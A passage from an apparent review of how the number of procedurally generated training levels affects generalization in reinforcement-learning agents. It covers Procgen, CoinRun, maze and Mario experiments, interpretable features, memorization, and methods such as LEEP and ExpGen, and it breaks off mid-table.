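Procgen offers some support for this explanation. Its Maze game uses the same generating algorithm and range of sizes as RandomMazes, but agents can see the whole maze. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed at most about 10,000 levels to close the gap in any of the sixteen games, far fewer than in RandomMazes. The comparison is imperfect because the two maze games also differ in graphics and the Procgen agents had no LSTM. A better test would use Procgen's memory mode, which can restrict the agent's view in Maze and several other games. Cobbe and colleagues report that these variants are much harder, but they varied the number of training levels only in the default versions.

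The need for memory cannot be the whole explanation, because CoinRun-Platforms agents also need it and their generalization gap almost closed by 6,400 levels. But those agents were still far from mastering their training levels, while the maze agents solved nearly all of theirs. CoinRun-Platforms agents also get a reward for every coin, so they earn something even when they search poorly, while a maze agent gets nothing unless it reaches the goal.

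The type of memory may matter too. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with LSTMs played both games almost perfectly given enough levels and training, but they suspected that other networks with memory might generalize better from fewer levels. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) compared several networks on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After a billion timesteps, a plain convolutional network with no memory solved 92 percent of test levels, while an ordinary LSTM solved only 74 percent. A network of convolutional LSTMs, which store their memory as a grid that matches the layout of the image, solved 99 percent.

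That large difference does not settle the question for mazes. Sokoban agents can see the whole puzzle, so they need memory mainly for planning, not for recalling places they have left. Guez and colleagues also compared test scores after a fixed amount of training. After 20 million timesteps, the ordinary LSTM had solved only 5 percent of levels and the convolutional version 80 percent, so the ordinary LSTM may have been slow to learn the game rather than poor at generalizing.

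*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence that harder mazes require more levels. Agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, in which they had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The mazes came in three types of increasing difficulty. Test scores rose with the number of levels and were lower for harder mazes, although the best agents reached the maximum score on their training levels in every case.

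Zhang and colleagues also measured how much agents could memorize. In some training mazes, they randomly swapped which objects were good and which were bad, so an agent could learn the right choices only by remembering each maze. Agents with small training sets still got close to the maximum score, and agents trained on 10,000 of the hardest mazes scored well above random play on those mazes. An agent can keep a high training score on thousands of mazes without a strategy that works on new ones, which fits the long-lasting gap in RandomMazes.

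### The same game with different rewards

The number of levels an agent needs can also depend on its rewards. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on up to 50,000 generated Super Mario Bros. levels. All agents earned rewards for making progress and finishing the level. "Runners" earned no other rewards, "killers" also earned them for defeating enemies, and "collectors" for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 held-out levels that agents won at least once in ten attempts.

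| Level count | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

All three types improved greatly between 100 and 10,000 levels. Beyond that, runners hardly improved, collectors gained another 10 points and killers lost 14. All agents trained for the same total number of timesteps, so those with 50,000 levels had less practice on each one. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies is riskier and may take more practice to learn reliably.

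They do not report how often agents won their training levels, so the runners' low score could come from too little training instead of overfitting. The test levels were also chosen to have more than ten coins and ten enemies each, and win rates would have been lower with a single attempt. The three columns can still be compared because the agents had the same network, training settings and test levels. If a reward for coins can change how much an agent gains from 40,000 extra levels, the number of levels needed may differ between versions of a game.

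## Train and test curves across the sixteen Procgen games

In CoinRun and its two companion games, agents needed between a few thousand and 64,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. These results are hard to compare across games because the agents also differed in their networks and training lengths. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues used the same algorithm, network and training length in all sixteen games. Agents overfit small training sets in almost every game, and they needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, agents trained on very large sets of levels also scored higher on those levels than agents trained on medium-sized sets did on theirs.

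### The experiment

Cobbe and colleagues used seven training set sizes in each game: 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 levels. They trained IMPALA-CNN agents with PPO in hard mode for 200 million timesteps, four times for each size. The 448 runs across the sixteen games took about 24 GPU-hours each, or nearly 11,000 GPU-hours in total. They considered this too much computation to repeat regularly and recommended a single set of 500 levels for routine comparisons.

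An agent trained on 100 levels had 2 million timesteps per level, while one trained on 100,000 levels had 2,000, enough for a few attempts at each.

The 10,000-level figure is approximate and applies to the games that needed the most levels. Each training set was about three times the size of the next smaller one, so a gap between training and test scores that was open at 3,000 levels and closed at 10,000 could have closed anywhere in between. The figure also depends on how small a gap counts as closed. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) looked at the same curves for Ninja and Climber and concluded that these games need more than 10,000 levels.

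### How the games differ

In the original CoinRun, agents scored almost perfectly on small training sets, and test scores climbed towards the training scores as the sets grew. In several Procgen games, training and test scores are both fairly low with 500 levels and rise together as more levels are added. The table shows five of these games. Cobbe and colleagues published the results as plots, so the first two columns give limits and approximate values based on the plots' scales.

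| Game | Training and test scores with 500 levels | Best test scores with any training set | Score without seeing the screen | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaveFlyer | both below 5 | about 10 | 2 | 13.4 |
| Plunder | both below 8 | about 20 | 3 | 30 |
| Heist | both below 6 | about 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Maze | both below 8 | above 9 | 4 | 10 |
| BigFish | both below 15 | above 20 | 0 | 40 |

In CaveFlyer and Plunder, agents trained on 500 levels scored so poorly on those levels that there was little room for a gap between training and test scores. Agents trained on more levels scored much higher on both training and test levels, so low scores at 500 levels do not mean that a game is too hard for PPO.

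In BossFight, where the player fights a large spaceship, every training and test score was between about 8 and 12 out of 13, even for agents trained on only 100 levels. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of Procgen that agents need 500 to 1,000 levels to generalize in all the games, but BossFight seems to be an exception. Its levels differ mainly in the boss's health, the number of rounds, the order of attacks and the position of meteors, so a player who can dodge and shoot in one level can probably do so in another.

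*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) reports exact scores on all sixteen games for a different algorithm, MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead before each action. The agents trained on 500 hard-mode levels for 30 million frames. The table gives normalized returns, where 0 is roughly the score of an agent that cannot see the screen and 1 is close to the best possible score.

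| Game | Player's task | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Find the cheese | 0.58 | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| Jumper | Find a carrot among platforms and spikes | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Climber | Climb platforms and collect stars | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Heist | Find keys and open locks in a maze | 0.13 | −0.17 | 0.30 |
| Miner | Dig for diamonds under falling boulders | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
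| StarPilot | Shoot enemies and dodge their fire | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CaveFlyer | Fly through caves to a goal | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Ninja | Jump between ledges and avoid bombs | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Leaper | Cross roads and rivers | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Chaser | Collect orbs and avoid enemies | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
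| FruitBot | Collect fruit and avoid other objects | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Dodgeball | Hit enemies with balls | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| BossFight | Defeat a large spaceship | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

CoinRun, Jumper, Climber and Miner have high training scores and much lower test scores, so training on more levels could help a lot. Maze is the extreme case, because the agents did worse on new mazes than an agent that cannot see the screen. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that PPO agents trained on few levels scored below random play on new mazes. Presumably the agents had memorized routes from the training mazes that led to dead ends in new ones, while a random player sometimes finds the cheese by chance.

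The gap between training and test scores is 0.04 or less in Dodgeball, BossFight, Chaser and FruitBot, although agents played well on both sets of levels in the first two games and badly on both in the last two. In Chaser, a version of MuZero that also learned to predict features of future images played well, scoring 0.89 on both sets, but its gap was barely different from that of the agents that played badly.

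The pattern also depends on the algorithm, so a game can have low training and test scores with one algorithm and high scores with another. In CaveFlyer, PPO agents trained on 500 levels had a normalized training score below about 0.26, while MuZero scored 0.91.

A small gap between training and test scores can widen without any change in how well the agent plays new levels. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy-mode Heist levels. After 8 million timesteps, they scored 2.88 on new levels, where random play scored 3.15. By 25 million timesteps, their score on the training levels had risen to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but their score on new levels had not changed.

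### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In many Procgen games, training scores rose once the training set passed a certain size, as they had in CoinRun-Platforms but unlike in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues again attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which nobody arranges the levels in order. An agent that learns a general skill on easy levels gets further in harder ones and learns the next skill there.

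In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell from 14.04 with 100 training levels to 10.36 with 1,600 because agents lost more advantage on familiar levels than they gained in general skill. Their test score, earned on new levels, rose by 6.69 points, from 2.22 to 8.91, while the gap between training and test scores shrank by 10.37 points, from 11.82 to 1.45. Beyond 1,600 levels, the gap had little room left to shrink, so the training score rose with the test score, reaching 15.96 with unlimited levels.

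So arithmetic partly explains the turn. It is harder to explain why test scores kept rising after the gap between train and test scores had nearly closed at 6,400 levels.

An agent trained on a large set of levels has little time to learn each one individually. It has 20 million timesteps per level with 100 levels but fewer than 5,000 with 409,600, so nearly everything it learns from the larger set has to work on other levels too.

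The curriculum can work even though a random sample of 100,000 levels contains about the same mixture of easy and hard levels as a sample of 100. If the explanation is right, agents trained on few levels do worse because they fail to carry skills from easy levels to hard ones.

### Evidence on the implicit curriculum

Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level in each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Ninja, and trained PPO agents on that level alone. After 200 million timesteps, the average return was zero in all eight games, because agents that start out acting at random almost never reach a reward on these levels. Agents do learn these games when they train on many levels, which fits the idea that easier levels make harder ones learnable. However, a single hand-picked level is very different from a random set of 1,000, which already includes many easy ones.

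A deliberate curriculum has also worked in at least one game, though easy levels can help only if they teach something that the next levels require. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) compared training at a fixed difficulty with training in which levels became harder as the agent improved. In Frogs, a road-crossing game, agents that trained only on levels of the highest difficulty made no progress in 40 million timesteps, while agents that started with easier levels won 57 percent of new levels at the highest difficulty. In Boulderdash, a digging game, the adaptive method got stuck at a difficulty of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its agents never trained on hard levels.

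The spacing of difficulty across training levels may also matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning for language models on problems that take several steps of reasoning. When the training problems cover a smooth range of difficulty, progress on easier problems leads to progress on slightly harder ones, but large jumps in difficulty cause long plateaus. If the same holds for games, a set of 100 levels could have jumps in difficulty that a set of 10,000 would fill in. However, the analysis varied only the number of reasoning steps, while game levels differ in many ways at once.

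Not every experiment has found that training scores rise with more levels. In the Procgen CoinRun experiment by Mandi and colleagues, they fell from 9.7 with 100 levels to 8.0 with 1,000 and 7.5 with 10,000. Each score comes from one agent. Scores could have risen with more levels or longer training, but up to 10,000 levels they fell as the training set grew, as is usual in supervised learning.

The MuZero experiments also varied the number of levels. The table gives average normalized returns across the sixteen games for plain MuZero and for a version that also learned to reconstruct the game's images.

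| Level count | MuZero training | MuZero test | With reconstruction, training | With reconstruction, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With more training levels, plain MuZero's test score rose almost tenfold while its training score stayed flat. With reconstruction, the training score was highest with unlimited levels. The same levels, with the same range of difficulty, therefore raised the training score of only one version. This weakens the case for difficulty as the only cause, since the agent also has to be able to learn from the extra variety. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers ran only one or two agents per game outside the 500-level condition, and at 500 levels the average training score with reconstruction ranged from 0.74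 to 0.88 between runs.

### How to test the explanation

The Procgen experiment changed the number of levels but not their mixture of difficulties, so it cannot separate the effect of a curriculum from other benefits of variety. For example, more varied images might help the network learn to recognize enemies and obstacles even if every level were equally hard.

A researcher could separate the two by training agents on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 levels of a single difficulty. If training scores still rose with the number of levels, a progression from easy to hard levels could not be the reason. The reverse experiment would keep the number of levels fixed and replace the easy ones with hard ones. If the curriculum explanation is correct, agents should do worse even on hard levels, despite more practice on them. A researcher could also record when agents first solve levels of each difficulty.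 Agents with large training sets should move on from easy levels to hard ones sooner than agents with medium-sized sets.

CoinRun's generator assigns each level one of three difficulties. For other Procgen games, researchers can use C-Procgen, a modified version of the benchmark that gives access to each level's properties. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it to sort 300 Leaper levels by four properties, including the number of car lanes. Each property had three grades, which made 81 combinations with an average of fewer than four levels each. The study used these groups to build a curriculum, but researchers could use the same sorting to build training sets that differ only in difficulty.

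### Training on a fixed sequence of levels

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents in easy mode on levels that always came in the same order, much as they do in an Atari game. Every episode began on the first level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and any failure ended the episode. The researchers then tested the agents on random sequences of levels.

When trained on a fixed sequence of levels, agents in most games became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But they did so badly on random sequences that Cobbe and colleagues concluded they had learned "almost nothing" about the game's levels in general. An agent cannot train on the tenth level until it can get past the first nine, so early in training it practises on only a few levels, however long the sequence is.

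The scoring makes the difference look larger than it would on single levels. Suppose an agent solves each level with probability $p$, independently of the others. The average number of levels it completes before failing is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An agent that solves 99 percent of CoinRun levels completes 99 in a row on average before failing, while one that solves 67 percent completes two. Each level is worth 10 points, so they would score 990 and 20. An agent that solves half the levels, about what an agent can do without seeing the screen, would score 10. Cobbe and colleagues plotted the CoinRun results on a scale that runs to 1,200 points, so scores of 10 and 20 look almost the same.

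The experiment shows a large failure to generalize, but the plots cannot show whether the agents had learned nothing or a modest amount. Testing them on one new level at a time would have settled that. The warning about benchmarks still holds, since a rising score on a fixed sequence of levels is weak evidence of how an agent would do on others.

### MiniGrid and later experiments

Agents can need far fewer training levels to generalize in a simpler environment. Andres and colleagues compared Ninja and Climber with four tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In two of the tasks, the agent has to get through a series of rooms, and in the other two it has to find keys, open doors and move obstacles to reach a ball. About 1,000 training levels brought test scores close to training scores in MiniGrid, compared with more than 10,000 in the two Procgen games. Andres and colleagues attribute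 the difference to the greater variety of Procgen levels.

That is plausible, but the MiniGrid and Procgen experiments also differed in other ways. MiniGrid agents receive a list of the objects in a 7 by 7 patch of cells, so they don't have to learn to recognize objects under changing graphics. They trained for only 10 to 20 million timesteps, with a method that imitates the agent's own best episodes and rewards exploration, while the Procgen agents trained with PPO for 200 million timesteps. Simple observations alone don't keep the number of training levels needed low, since agents in RandomMazes also saw only a small patch of cells and needed about 64,000 levels.

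More recent experiments have each covered a single game and fewer training set sizes. In the Super Mario Bros. experiment by Arimura and colleagues, which used 100 to 50,000 training levels, each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of winning a new level by an average of 3.70 for runners, 2.83 for killers and 4.34 for collectors. The raw win rates imply that runners' odds rose more than eightfold between 100 and 1,000 levels but only doubled between 1,000 and 10,000.

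*Latent learning* (2025) compared agents trained on 100 and 3,072 maps of a grid world and found that those trained on 100 did much worse on its tests. *Reinforcement Learning for High-Level Strategic Control in Tower Defense Games* (2024) trained agents on 5, 10 or 20 levels drawn from a set of 40, with five different draws for each number. Even with 20 levels, the agents did worse on new levels than agents trained separately for each level. The study suggests that each level may need its own strategy, in which case more levels would not help much. But 20 levels is a fifth of the smallest training set in the Procgen experiment, so the agents may have had too few.

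## What agents learn from few levels and from many

The CoinRun and Procgen curves show how scores change with the number of training levels, but not what the agents learn. On a small set of levels, an agent can score well without learning the game, because it can recognize each level by details such as the background and repeat what worked there before. Researchers have offered two explanations of why such agents fail on new levels, one based on the features the network learns to detect and the other on how an agent should act when its training leaves it unsure what a new level requires.

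### Features in CoinRun networks

The researchers who trained CoinRun agents on up to 100,000 levels also examined the networks' internal activity. A network trained with PPO chooses actions and also estimates the value of each situation, which in CoinRun is roughly the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for the time it will take. The researchers traced this estimate back to a middle layer and grouped the layer's activity into eight features. They could then see which parts of an image each feature responded to, and whether that feature raised or lowered the estimate.

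Researchers found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies in an agent trained on many levels. To check that the agent used these features, they edited the network's weights to remove the one for buzzsaws. The agent then died on buzzsaws in 12.8 percent of levels, up from 0.4 percent, while its deaths from other causes did not increase. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent died on them in 32 percent of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides that feature.

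In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the features instead focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end. An agent that is certain to get the coin in 200 timesteps should start with an estimate of $0.999^{200}$, or 82 percent of the coin's value, and the estimate should climb steadily as the coin gets closer. An agent cannot see the coin from the start of a level, so it can only make such an estimate if it has learned how long that particular level takes. The researchers concluded that the agent had probably memorized the time left in each level.

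To test how this changes with the number of levels, two researchers separately rated how interpretable the eight features were in both agents at each level count. They rated a feature highly if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. They did not see the level counts. The table gives the average and range of the four ratings at each count.

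| Level count | Features judged interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 84 | 70–96 |

The large increase in interpretable features comes between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels, where test scores also rise from 74 to 99 percent. The match is not exact, because agents trained on 3,000 levels already solved 90 percent of new levels with only about a third of their features judged interpretable. Either these agents played well with features that people could not make sense of, or the method missed some of what they had learned.

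The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the ratings. They were subjective, and one of the 100-level agents received ratings of both 53 and 9 percent. The raters could also partly guess the level count from the smoothness of the value estimates. They stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could exaggerate it. The researchers call the results "primarily illustrative". These flaws alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 14 and 85 percent, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

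### The diversity hypothesis

From these results the researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features tend to appear if and only if the training levels are varied enough. They reason that people can usually make sense of a feature only if it is general, and that a network doesn't need general features when it can fit a few levels individually. They are less confident that variety is sufficient, because a feature also has to be useful for the task, so they expect variety to produce interpretable features often but not always.

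The hypothesis applies separately to each level of abstraction. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, and the researchers found interpretable features only in the layer that locates objects. The game has few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorized particular combinations of colours. The later layers, which deal with the game's few simple rules, were also hard to interpret.

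One experiment in "Understanding RL Vision" fits the paper's diversity hypothesis badly. The researchers retrained the network with generated graphics and with noise added to the images, hoping that more visual variety would make a standard feature visualization method work, but it made no noticeable difference. They suggest that variety may matter only when the task requires the agent to deal with it, and they still consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

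### Memorizing the time left

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same sign of memorization in Procgen's Ninja. They compared two levels that open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs but have different backgrounds. A PPO agent needed 24 timesteps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. After training on 200 levels, the agent gave the shorter level a higher value from the first image, although it could distinguish the levels only by their backgrounds. Its value estimate also rose almost in a straight line over the course of a level, unlike that of an agent trained on 10,000 levels.

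PPO agents usually use one network both to choose actions and to estimate value. At the start of both Ninja levels, the right action is to move right regardless of the background, but an accurate value estimate depends on the background. Training the shared network to estimate value therefore tends to make it encode details of particular levels, and the policy may come to depend on them. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on six level counts from 200 to 10,000 and found that agents trained on more levels estimated value less accurately but scored higher on new levels.

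That pattern alone does not show that accurate value estimates cause poor generalization, since the number of levels could affect both. Their agents with separate policy and value networks provide better evidence. The value network still appeared to memorize the time left, yet these agents generalized better than ordinary PPO agents, so memorization seems to do less harm when it is confined to the value network.

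Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how easy it was to identify the current training level from a network's features. In Procgen, a separate policy network held 20 percent less information about the level than a network shared by the policy and value function, while a separate value network held 35 percent more. They also proved that even the best possible policy features generally reveal something about the level. For instance, a feature that detects lava responds more often in levels with more lava. Finding information about the level in a network is therefore not proof of overfitting.

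### Uncertainty about new levels

Ghosh and colleagues explain the failure differently. Even if the screen shows everything about a level, an agent with limited training may not know what the image implies. Their otter-finding robot, for example, did better looking through windows than relying on maps it misread. A robot that can't be sure it is reading a new map correctly can't be sure where the otters are, even if the map shows them.

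They formalize this with Bayesian probability. Let $D$ be everything the agent experienced in training. Many versions of the game are consistent with $D$: they agree about the training levels but differ about what works on others. Each version $M$ has a probability $P(M \mid D)$. If the probabilities are well founded, a policy's expected return in testing is its average return across the versions:

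$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{test}}(\pi) \mid D\big] = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

This is the same as playing a game in which someone secretly picks a version at the start of each episode. The agent cannot observe the choice, so it faces a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), even if the original game is fully observed. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. In a fully observed game, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation. In a POMDP, acting optimally may require the agent to remember what it has tried or, if it has no memory, to choose actions at random.

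For example, suppose each level shows a picture that determines which of three doors is the exit. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong door and keeps choosing until it finds the exit or has made 20 choices. On the training levels, the best policy is to open the right door first for each picture, which loses no points. Suppose the agent then sees a new picture, and door A has a 2/3 probability of being the exit and doors B and C have 1/6 each, based on the training levels.

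| Policy on the new picture | Average number of wrong doors |
|---|---|
| Always open A | 6.7 |
| Choose at random, with equal chances | 2.0 |
| Choose at random, with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 | 1.7 |
| Open A first, then doors not yet tried | 0.5 |

The policy that always opens door A is right two-thirds of the time, but otherwise it repeats the same mistake 20 times. It does worse than random play, and would need to be right more than 90 percent of the time to do better. The best policy without memory chooses each door in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is correct, which here gives chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An agent with memory can instead rule out the doors it has already tried. But on the training pictures the agent already knows the answer, so elimination doesn't change its score and training doesn't reward learning it.

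More training levels reduce the problem by making the agent more certain about new pictures. If its first choice were right 99 percent of the time, it would lose only 0.2 points on average by always repeating that choice, so it would gain little from hedging.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of clothing. An agent had to guess which of ten categories a picture belonged to, and could guess again if it was wrong. They trained it with deep Q-learning on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or kept repeating its wrong answer. Two modified agents, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination, did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones.

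Making every action somewhat random, as PPO's usual bonus for varied actions encourages, is not a reliable substitute. An agent should be random only where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a series of left-or-right choices in which the reward is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. An agent that picks a side at random and sticks to it succeeds in half its attempts. With ten choices, an agent that picks at random every time succeeds in one attempt out of 1,024.

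The best policy may even use an action that would be wrong in every version of the game. Suppose one button adds 1 point in half the versions and subtracts 2 in the rest, and a second button does the reverse. One of the buttons is the best choice in each version, but an agent that does not know which version it faces should press neither, because pressing either one loses half a point on average.

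### LEEP

An exact solution would require a probability for every possible version of a Procgen game, which nobody can calculate. Ghosh and colleagues therefore developed an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It works as follows:

1. Draw several new sets of levels from the training levels, with repeats allowed. The sets overlap, but each leaves out some levels.
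2. Train a separate policy on each set with PPO. The experiments used four policies. Where the training levels leave the right action unclear, the policies may learn different ones.
3. Combine the policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

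4. During training, penalize each policy for differing from the combined one. This discourages solutions that work only on one set of levels.
5. Use the combined policy on new levels.

If three policies always go left and the fourth always goes right, taking the maximum probability for each action and rescaling gives a combined policy that goes each way half the time. Averaging would give one that goes left 75 percent of the time. Taking the maximum keeps an action likely even when only one policy favours it, and it worked better than averaging in tests on Maze.

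The main experiment compared LEEP with PPO on 200 easy-mode levels of four games. After 25 million timesteps, LEEP scored 6.53 on new mazes and PPO scored 5.11. Finding the cheese is worth 10 points, so LEEP solved about 65 percent of the mazes and PPO about 51 percent. LEEP also scored higher in Heist, 3.73 to 2.84. The difference was small in BigFish, and there was none in Dodgeball, although LEEP scored higher there with longer training. LEEP did at least as well as PPO on the training levels, so it did not narrow the gap between its scores on training and new levels merely by playing the training levels badly.

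In Maze, Ghosh and colleagues also compared the two methods with 50, 100 and 200 training levels. With 50, PPO's score on the training mazes rose, but its score on new mazes eventually fell below that of the untrained network, which acts at random. LEEP's score on new mazes did not collapse in this way. PPO probably did worse for the same reason as in the three-door example. An agent without memory that makes a wrong turn in a new maze sees the same image whenever it returns to the same place, so it tends to repeat the mistake until time runs out.

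Results across all sixteen games are much less favourable to LEEP. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) reports that LEEP had higher test scores than PPO in only three games, Maze, Heist and BigFish. In StarPilot, LEEP's test score was 3.2 and PPO's was 24.9. But LEEP's training score was also only 5.3, so it had failed to learn the game even on its training levels. Its four policies have to share the 25 million timesteps, which probably leaves each with too little practice. These results count against LEEP as a general method, but they provide little evidence about whether uncertainty explains PPO's failures in Maze.

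### Memory and exploration

An agent with memory could in principle learn to work by elimination, but it can also use its memory to recognize training levels. Zisselman and colleagues demonstrated this by training an agent with memory on 128 levels of a version of Maze that hid the walls and the goal. Nothing visible identified a level, but the agent could find the walls by bumping into them and work out from its movements which maze it was in. It memorized the training mazes, solving 85 percent of them, but did about as well as random play on new ones.

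Ghosh and colleagues got similar results in the ordinary game. They trained a network with memory that identified the current training level with more than 99 percent accuracy, and gave its output to a PPO agent. The agent scored 5.25 on new mazes, hardly better than its 5.11 without this help.

Memory is more useful if training gives the agent a reason to search. Zisselman and colleagues trained agents with memory to visit as many different places as possible, instead of rewarding them for reaching the goal. With 200 training mazes, the gap between training and test scores was only 1.7 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for agents trained to reach the goal. The gap was also smaller in Jumper (8.5 against 27.5 percent) and Miner (4.3 against 13.1 percent). An agent can reach the goal by following a fixed route for each maze, but exploring the whole maze takes much more varied behaviour,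 which the researchers suggest is harder to memorize.

They used this in a method called ExpGen, which trains ten policies to earn the game's reward and one to explore. On a new level, the agent follows the ten when enough of them agree and explores when they do not. After training on 200 mazes, ExpGen solved 83 percent of new ones. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) found that adapting during a level also helps agents that learn from recorded play. Its adaptive agents, trained on recordings from 1,000 mazes, solved 79 percent of new mazes, more than agents that ignored their uncertainty or simply acted cautiously.

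### Comparing the two explanations

Learned features best explain why agents attend to the wrong parts of the image, such as the background in CoinRun or the timer in Sonic, and why their value estimates follow the time left. The epistemic POMDP does not explain these findings, because it concerns only which actions are best given what the agent has learned. It is better than learned features at explaining how agents can do worse than random play, and why changing how they act after a mistake can help even if they detect the same things. The explanations are compatible, since an agent that detects the wrong things will also be wrong more often about new levels.

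The two explanations suggest different ways to improve generalization when the number of levels stays fixed. If the main problem is that the network learns features that identify particular levels, discouraging it from doing so should raise test scores. Hedging or exploring should help more if the main problem is the agent's uncertainty about what to do. The table compares PPO with ExpGen and with IDAAC, a method from Raileanu and Fergus that separates the policy and value networks and trains the policy network to discard information about how far through a level the agent is. All the scores come from Zisselman and colleagues and are for agents trained on 200 levels.

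| Game | PPO, training / test | IDAAC, training / test | ExpGen, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 / 2.9 | 21.8 / 18.5 | 7.0 / 6.0 |
| Miner | 11.3 / 7.8 | 11.5 / 9.5 | 9.0 / 8.0 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.6 | 6.4 / 5.6 | 9.6 / 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 / 2.4 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 9.4 / 7.4 |

Each explanation fits some of the games. In Miner, IDAAC raised the test score by 1.7 points with almost no change in the training score, while ExpGen hardly raised the test score. In Maze, IDAAC narrowed the gap only by lowering the training score, while ExpGen gained 2.7 points on new levels. The route through a maze depends on its exact layout, so an agent cannot ignore what makes each maze different. In BigFish, IDAAC's training score also more than doubled, so much of its advantage came from learning the game better, and the game fits the feature explanation less well than its test scores suggest.

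More levels should help in either case, by making accidental details less useful and by leaving the agent less uncertain about new levels. The agent's abilities before training may matter too. *Witness* (2026) used fixed sets of levels to train a model that could already complete some levels of several puzzle games. The model's gains carried over to new layouts with the same rules. Its earlier knowledge may have ruled out many of the wrong lessons that it could otherwise have learned from a small set of levels.

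Researchers could separate the two effects by training ExpGen and PPO on 50 to 10,000 Maze levels and rating how interpretable the networks' features are at each count. If uncertainty is the main problem, ExpGen's advantage should be largest with few levels and shrink as PPO agents become reliable on new mazes. If PPO's test scores rise only once its features become interpretable, that would favour the feature explanation. So far, the feature ratings cover only CoinRun, and the LEEP comparison in Maze stops at 200 levels.

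## Network size and training time at different level counts

Each curve of test score against level count comes from one network and one length of training, and changing either can change the curve. In CoinRun, a better network helped a lot with a few thousand training levels but not at all with 100. Researchers know less about the effect of training time. On small sets of levels, training longer has mostly raised training scores while test scores stayed the same or fell, whereas agents with unlimited levels can keep improving for billions of timesteps.

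### Two networks on the same CoinRun levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained both Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN on all nine CoinRun training sets. IMPALA-CNN can score higher than Nature-CNN on new levels because it plays better in general, which also raises its training score, or because its score drops less from training levels to new ones. The table shows how much of the difference comes from each. All figures are percentages of levels solved or differences between those percentages.

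| Level count | Nature-CNN test | IMPALA-CNN test | IMPALA-CNN's lead | Part from higher training score | Part from smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.79 | 66.58 | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
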